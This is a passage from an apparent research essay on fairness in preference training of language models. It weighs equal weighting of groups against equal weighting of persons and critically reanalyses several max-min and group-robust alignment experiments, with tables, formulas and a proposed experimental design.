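Merging the nine small groups into a single category of "others" does not solve the problem. No answer satisfies more than a ninth of that category, so its average stays low and the model still gives A only 10 per cent of the time. The merger also removes any requirement to divide the other 90 per cent of the answers fairly among the nine groups. Giving them all to one group produces the same average for the category and leaves the other eight with nothing.

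### Who should decide

If the developer recognises only one of the nine small groups and counts everybody else as a single group, that small group gets its answer about 48 per cent of the time. This falls to 10 per cent if the developer recognises all nine. Each small group therefore has a reason to seek recognition for itself and oppose it for the others. The majority can gain by having some of its members join a small group. When 11 people did this, 90 per cent of the population secured all the answers. Kim and colleagues' limit based on population share is meant to prevent this sort of gain.

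Sceptics have long doubted that anyone can choose groups in a principled way. Mansbridge quotes two critics of a law on advisory boards, who remarked in 1981 that common sense rebels against representing left-handers or redheads. In reply, she points to four circumstances in which a disadvantaged group has reason to want representatives who share its members' experience:

- The group mistrusts outsiders, so its members communicate better with one of their own.
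- Its interests are not yet fully articulated.
- People have historically questioned its members' ability to rule.
- Past discrimination has left the political system with little legitimacy in its eyes.

These criteria exclude redheads and people who like short answers, but they only partly support equality between groups. The measures Mansbridge has in mind bring a group's share of the seats closer to its share of the population, and she considers them necessary only where something has pushed its representation below that level. In preference training, this would justify correcting a pool of raters that contains too few religious people, but not giving each religious person nine times the influence of a secular person.

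Someone still has to apply the criteria. If the developer does so alone, the choice of groups reflects the developer's judgment, even if the raters are perfectly representative. Coyne warns that companies could use public input to appear less responsible for outcomes they still largely control. A panel drawn by lot would have a better claim to decide, but its majority could refuse to recognise the minority that needs protection. Giving every group an equal vote would require an agreed list of groups, which the panel is supposed to produce.

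A developer could reduce the stakes of choosing groups by publishing the candidate groupings and showing how the model's answers change under each, so that people can challenge a group boundary before it takes effect.

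## What experiments show about gains and losses

To measure the conflict between equal standing for groups and equal standing for individuals, an experiment needs groups that want incompatible answers and share one policy, since otherwise a better model could please all of them. It also needs a baseline model trained with equal weight for each person, and separate results for each group so that readers can work out how both the average person and the average group fare. The main experiments only partly meet these conditions.

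| Experiment | Groups | Shared policy | Opposed preferences | Equal person weighting as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Two groups of simulated raters | Probably | Partly | Yes, but with different training data |
| Ramesh and colleagues, synthetic data | Two groups, 80/20 | In one variant | In some variants | Yes |
| Ramesh and colleagues, opinion survey | Five countries | No | Yes | No |
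| Mukherjee and colleagues | Minority of 1 to 20 per cent | Yes | In one task | No |
| Srewa and colleagues | Countries, or US demographic groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Demographic Pluralism* | Demographic groups within a country | No preference training | Not relevant | Yes, for predictions |

### Gains for both groups

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the raters in their larger tests. In one dataset, some raters wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and others wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers trained a single reward model on both groups' choices and varied the ratio between the groups. The last column below shows the average accuracy across the two groups, weighted by group size.

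| Ratio | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average of the two groups | Average across persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Chakraborty and colleagues report a total accuracy that falls along with the minority's, but this total is the simple average of the two groups' accuracies. When each person counts equally, accuracy is about the same at a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1 as at 1:1.

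These figures give a rough idea of how equal group weighting would affect accuracy. If the model trained on equal groups served a population split 10 to 1, its average accuracy across persons would be 0.671, compared with 0.689 for the model trained on the population's own mix. That is a drop of less than 2 percentage points, but accuracy for members of the minority would rise by 28 points. Their real gain would probably be smaller, because a developer in such a population would usually have much less data from the minority.

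The loss is small partly because the groups' preferences overlap. When the groups disagree about a pair of responses, a single reward model can match only one group's preference, so the two accuracies add up to 1 on those pairs. At 1:1, the accuracies across all pairs add up to 1.37. If both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37 per cent of them.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those it gave before this training. The table shows how often the trained model did better by each group's standard. The average across persons for a 10:1 population is in brackets.

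| Group A / group B | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 (57.7) | 56.0 / 52.0 (55.6) | 55.1 / 45.1 (54.2) |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 (54.6) | 53.7 / 54.0 (53.8) | 54.0 / 46.0 (53.2) |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 (57.6) | 55.9 / 52.6 (55.6) | 56.0 / 45.0 (55.0) |

On this evidence, max-min training leaves neither group worse off. In the friendly/unfriendly dataset, it scores higher than the 10:1 baseline for both the majority (57.8 versus 56.0 per cent) and the minority (55.6 versus 45.0 per cent), so it also leads when each person counts equally.

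However, the comparison with the 10:1 baseline is not quite fair. Each dataset has only one max-min model, and its two reward models are described as trained on data from 60 raters split evenly between the groups. The 1:1 baseline is therefore the right comparison for the training method. Max-min still scores higher for both groups in every dataset, but usually by only 1 to 3 points. Balancing the pooled data alone accounts for between 46 and 80 per cent of the minority's gain over the 10:1 baseline.

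Those small leads could be due to chance. The test used 50 prompts, and if there was one comparison per prompt, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The minority's lead over the 10:1 baseline is easier to believe because it is between 10 and 15 points in all three datasets.

One model can improve both for people who want friendly answers and for people who want unfriendly ones. This may be partly because GPT-4 compared each answer with the original model's, so a general improvement in quality counts as a gain for both groups. It is also unclear whether the model was given a description of the group's preference when it wrote its answers. If it was, the test did not involve a shared policy.

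In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the two groups' preferences were plainly compatible. In simulated data, 80 per cent of the raters wanted film reviews with a positive sentiment and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority hardly cared about length, so it lost little or nothing under max-min training. This is a good reason to look for neglected preferences, but it does not help a developer choose between groups that want incompatible answers.

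### What adaptation adds to equal group weights

To find out how much the adaptive weights of group robust preference optimization add to equal group weighting, Ramesh and colleagues compared three kinds of weights on synthetic data:

- Pooled weights follow the amount of data from each group.
- Inverse-size weights divide each comparison's weight by the size of its group, which gives the groups equal total weight.
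- Adaptive weights start from this correction for size and then respond to the losses.

The data consisted of 300 pairwise comparisons among eight possible actions, and the experiment ran 20 times. In the versions with unequal groups, one group supplied 80 per cent of the comparisons.

In the main version of this test, the two groups do not actually disagree. A situation consists of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, between 0 and 1, and an action is a whole number $y$ from 0 to 7. Working through the formulas gives the same reward for both groups:

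$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{1}\left[a\cos(\pi x_j) + \frac{3}{a}\sin(\pi x_j)\right], \qquad a = 1+\frac{y}{8}$$

The groups differ only in the order in which the model receives the features. A single set of parameters cannot fit both orders, so one group's data interferes with the other's. The test therefore measures competition for the model's limited capacity, not a conflict over what the model should do.

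In one variant reported in the appendix, the features are the same for both groups, so the model cannot tell them apart and has to use a shared policy. The first group's reward is still $R$, but the second group's is

$$R' = \sum_{j=0}^{1}\left[3a\cos(\pi x_j) + \frac{1}{a}\sin(\pi x_j)\right]$$

Each group's best action is always either the lowest or the highest. If situations are spread evenly, the two groups want opposite extremes in about a third of them and the same action in the rest. This setup is much closer to the conflict between groups and individuals.

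Ramesh and colleagues tested adaptive and inverse-size weights with direct preference optimization and with identity preference optimization, a related method that uses a squared loss to discourage overconfident policies. When the groups differed only in size, adaptive weights were slightly better than inverse-size weights under direct preference optimization and exactly as good under identity preference optimization, so almost all the benefit for the worst-served group came from weighting groups equally.

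Adaptation helped more when one group's comparisons were harder to learn from, for instance because the two actions in each pair had similar rewards. In such cases, the adaptive method with direct preference optimization had the lowest reward error, which is the reward that the worst-served group loses because the model picks the wrong action. With the squared loss, adaptation reduced the worst group's loss on new comparisons but produced larger reward errors than unweighted training. A developer who monitored only the loss would have wrongly concluded that the model's choices had become better for that group.

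These results have two limitations. Every simulated rater chose the action with the higher reward, so disagreement within a group never caused a high loss, and the experiment cannot show how much weight the method would waste on a divided group. Ramesh and colleagues also report only the worst-served group's results, so readers cannot calculate what the other group lost or how the average person fared.

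The second experiment trained Gemma-2B on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model had to prefer a country's most popular answer to another answer picked at random. Over five runs, adaptive weights gave a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst-served country than pooled weights did, and narrowed the gap between countries. But the experiment didn't test fixed, equal weights, so the gain could come from equalising the countries' weights, from adaptation or from both.

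The survey experiment does not test equality between persons either, because group size is measured in questions, not people. India and China are by far the most populous of the five countries, but they supplied the fewest questions and together have only 27 per cent of the weight in pooled training. People who disagreed with their country's most popular answer have no influence under either method. The prompt also named the country, so the countries did not have to share a policy.

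### Extra weight cannot replace missing data

When each group has its own reward model, as in MaxMin-RLHF, each model's estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1 per cent minority supplies 100 and the majority 9,900, so the error for the minority is about ten times as large. The max-min objective may then give great weight to a minority reward estimate that is mostly noise.

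In SharedRep-RLHF, the alternative that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, the groups share part of their reward models. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features that describes a prompt and response, the reward for group $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u$$

The matrix $B$ turns the features into a small number of shared traits, and $w_u$ measures how much group $u$ values each trait. For example, two traits might be brevity and a positive tone. The developer can learn to recognise both from the whole dataset, and needs the minority's own comparisons only to learn how its members weigh them.

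In the film-review task, the simulated majority wanted short reviews, while the minority weighted brevity at 30 per cent and positive sentiment at 70 per cent. In a mathematics task, both groups weighted correctness at 20 per cent, but the majority put the other 80 per cent on brevity and the minority put it on elaborate, step-by-step explanations. The mathematics task involves a real conflict because an answer can hardly be both brief and elaborate.

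Each cell below gives the minority's score, the majority's score and the average across persons.

| Task | Minority's share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1% | 0.590 / 0.445 / 0.446 | 0.687 / 0.693 / 0.693 |
| Reviews | 20% | 0.673 / 0.523 / 0.553 | 0.725 / 0.750 / 0.745 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 / 0.405 / 0.403 | 0.310 / 0.598 / 0.595 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 / 0.574 / 0.536 | 0.293 / 0.587 / 0.558 |
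| Mathematics | 15% | 0.317 / 0.538 / 0.505 | 0.277 / 0.530 / 0.492 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 / 0.522 / 0.477 | 0.270 / 0.599 / 0.533 |

For comparison, a max-min policy trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority on reviews, and 0.415 and 0.784 on mathematics. So poor reward models can hurt both groups. With a 1 per cent minority, the majority's score on reviews was barely half its score with the true rewards, perhaps because training kept optimizing for an inaccurate estimate of what the minority wanted.

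Sharing the representation recovered part of this loss. On reviews, it closed 34 to 44 per cent of the minority's gap to the true-reward policy, and the majority did better too. On mathematics, it closed 40 to 54 per cent of the gap when the minority's share was 10 per cent or less. The largest improvement came at a 5 per cent share, where the minority's score rose from 0.137 to 0.288.

SharedRep-RLHF is less successful on mathematics when the minority is larger. With a minority of 15 per cent, MaxMin-RLHF was better for both groups. At 20 per cent, MaxMin-RLHF gave each member of the minority 0.026 more than SharedRep-RLHF and each member of the majority 0.077 less. Because the majority is four times as large, its combined loss would be about twelve times the minority's combined gain. A developer who follows the max-min rule would choose MaxMin-RLHF, while one who maximises the average across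 persons would choose SharedRep-RLHF. This comparison assumes that the two groups' scores are on a common scale, which is doubtful because they measure different qualities.

The scores also vary erratically. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better for a 1 per cent minority than for a 5 or 10 per cent minority, which is hard to explain by the amount of data. The published margins of error are only about 0.003 and probably do not include variation between training runs.

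A third task used dialogues from the dataset of Bai and colleagues. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority weighted helpfulness at 30 per cent and harmlessness at 70 per cent. In this task the majority was the worse-served group. With a 1 per cent minority, the shared representation raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The result was therefore worse by the max-min standard, although the majority's win rate against the true-reward policy rose from 41 to 43 per cent.

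Mukherjee and colleagues' guarantee for the shared method is too optimistic for small groups. Their bound on the error in each group's reward depends on the total number of comparisons, not on how many the group supplied. Taken literally, it would apply even to a group that supplied none, though nobody could learn how such a group balances the traits. The proof seems to go wrong where it takes the group's error outside a sum over all groups, as if every group had the same error. The minority's own data still mattered in the review experiment, where its score under the shared method fell from 0.725 to 0.687 as its share fell from 20 to 1 per cent.

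None of these tests includes a pooled model, so they do not show how much the average person loses under the max-min objective compared with equal person weighting.

### Averages that count groups

The experiments by Srewa and colleagues come closer to a real conflict between groups, because one model has to give a single answer for all of them. They used a worldwide opinion survey, with countries as the groups, and a US survey with demographic groups. In one task the model predicted the share of people who choose each option, and in the other it ranked the options by popularity. Each group scored the prediction by its similarity to that group's opinions, as estimated by a separate model.

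They compared three ways of combining these scores during training: the minimum, the average and APPA's adaptive weights. The table gives results for the worldwide survey. Each cell shows the average score across countries, followed by the score of the worst-served country.

| Task and model | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
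| Shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

The adaptive rule had the best results in every row. Its largest improvement over the average rule for the worst-served country was 28 per cent, for Gemma on the ranking task. The minimum rule did not always protect the worst-served country, which did slightly worse than under the average rule when Gemma and Llama predicted shares.

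This pattern would be impossible if training had fully achieved each rule's aim, because no other rule could then beat the average rule on the average or the minimum rule on the minimum. The table therefore reflects how easy each rule is to train with, as well as what it aims for. One possible reason for the pattern is that training on the minimum discards most of the groups' scores at every step. Training and evaluation may also calculate the minimum differently. The minimum rule appears to take the lowest score for each answer separately, whereas the evaluation averages each country's scores over all questions before finding the worst-served country. The table does not report variation between training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

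Only one row, Llama on the ranking task, clearly shows the expected trade-off between the average and minimum rules. There, the minimum rule raised the worst-served country's score by 0.014 and lowered the average across countries by 0.075.

The US results are less uniform. The adaptive rule was best for Gemma and Llama when they predicted shares, but for the small Qwen model the minimum rule had the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780. On the ranking task, the worst-off group also did slightly better under the minimum rule than under the adaptive rule for Llama and Qwen.

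The average rule counts groups equally, so India and Australia have the same weight in both training and the results, and each Australian has roughly fifty times the influence of each Indian. Readers cannot recalculate the worldwide results by headcount without every country's scores and population.

The calculation would be even harder for the US survey because its groups overlap. A white Protestant Republican man belongs to four of them, so adding up the results weighted by group size would count him four times. Averaging across people requires results for individuals, or at least for non-overlapping combinations of traits.

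### Better predictions from equal weights

*Demographic Pluralism* compares group weights directly, but its method predicts how a country's population would answer a survey question and involves no preference training. A language model picks the demographic traits that seem relevant, and the method combines them into groups. It then generates several viewpoints for each group, predicts an answer distribution for each viewpoint and averages these distributions within the group. Finally, it combines the group averages into one national prediction.

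This last step can use three kinds of weights. Population weights reflect each group's estimated share of the country, while equal weights are the same for every group. Inverse weights are proportional to one minus the group's share, so small groups get slightly more weight than large ones. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual opinions, from 0 (identical) to 1, for 28,763 combinations of country and question.

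| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights reduce the distance by 0.5 to 3 per cent, a small advantage that is consistent across three runs. Inverse weights give almost the same result because they are nearly equal when there are many groups. With 20 groups, a group with a 20 per cent share has an inverse weight of 4.2 per cent, and a group with a 1 per cent share has one of 5.2 per cent.

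Population weights do worse because the predictions are imperfect, and the predictions are less accurate for groups with larger weights. If the predictions for all groups were perfect, population weights would give exactly the right answer, since the target is the opinion of a population in which everyone counts once.

To see how this works, let $s_g$ be the share of group $g$, $w_g$ its weight, $\mu_g$ the true support for an answer within the group and $e_g$ the error in the prediction. The error in the national estimate is then

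$$\sum_g w_g e_g + \sum_g (w_g - s_g)\,\mu_g$$

The first sum is the error from the group predictions, and the second is the error from using the wrong weights. Population weights make the second sum zero, but they can make the first one large. Suppose one group has 90 per cent of the people, and 60 per cent of its members support an answer. In the other group, 50 per cent support it, so national support is 59 per cent. If the model predicts 80 per cent for the large group and 48 per cent for the small one, population weights give 76.8 per cent and equal weights give 64 per cent. Equal weights are the wrong weights, but they come closer to the true figure here because they rely less on the bad prediction for the large group.

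Population weights may do worse for two other reasons. The method estimates a group's share of the population by multiplying the shares of its traits, as if age, religion and education were independent, so the weights are inaccurate. Also, if the errors in different groups are independent and about the same size, they cancel out best when all groups have the same weight.

The experiments use equal group weights to estimate more accurately what a population of equally important people thinks. The results therefore don't support equal standing for groups as a matter of fairness. If predictions for large groups improved enough, population weights would give the more accurate estimate.

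### How to measure the trade-off

A better experiment would start with questions on which real people want incompatible replies. The researchers would first check, with people who take no further part, that most members of one group choose reply A and most members of the other choose reply B. They could add two sets of control questions, one on which the groups agree and one with a compromise reply that both accept. Max-min training should cause only small losses on the control questions. If the losses are just as small on the questions that divide the groups, the conflict is less serious than the theory suggests.

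In most of the experiments above, smaller minorities also supplied fewer comparisons, so it is hard to tell whether they did badly because they had little weight or because their reward models were poor. To separate these causes, the population shares must be known and independent of the amount of data. Researchers could define populations with splits of 50/50, 80/20, 90/10 and 99/1, and for each split train some models with 100 comparisons from the small group and others with 1,000. They would correct the weights for the number of comparisons. If the small group does better with more data while its weight stays the same, estimation error was part of its problem.

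For each population, the researchers would train several models from the same starting point, with the same number of steps:

1. one with equal person weighting;
2. one with fixed, equal group weights;
3. one with the max-min objective;
4. one that aims for a proportional outcome.

Comparing the first two models would isolate the effect of counting groups instead of individuals. Comparing the second and third would show what priority for the worst-served group adds. The prompts must not reveal the user's group, even indirectly through dialect or topic. A simple check is to train a classifier to guess the group from the prompt and confirm that it does no better than chance.

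Members of each group who supplied no training data would then judge the finished models. A suitable measure is how often people get the reply they prefer, since this avoids the arbitrary scale of learned rewards. The judges could also rate how much each reply matters, to show whether the group that gains has more or less at stake. With 2,000 independent judgments per group, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 50 prompts. Each model would also need several training runs.

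Researchers should report results for each group, the average across persons, the average across groups and the worst group's result. The average across groups alone could miss the effect. Suppose a population is split 90/10, and equal person weighting gives members of the large group their preferred reply 95 per cent of the time and members of the small group 5 per cent, while max-min training gives members of both groups theirs half the time. The average across groups is 50 per cent in both cases, but the average across persons falls from 86 to 50 per cent and the worst group's result rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Researchers should also publish results for individuals, since a group's average can hide the results of members who disagree with the rest of the group.
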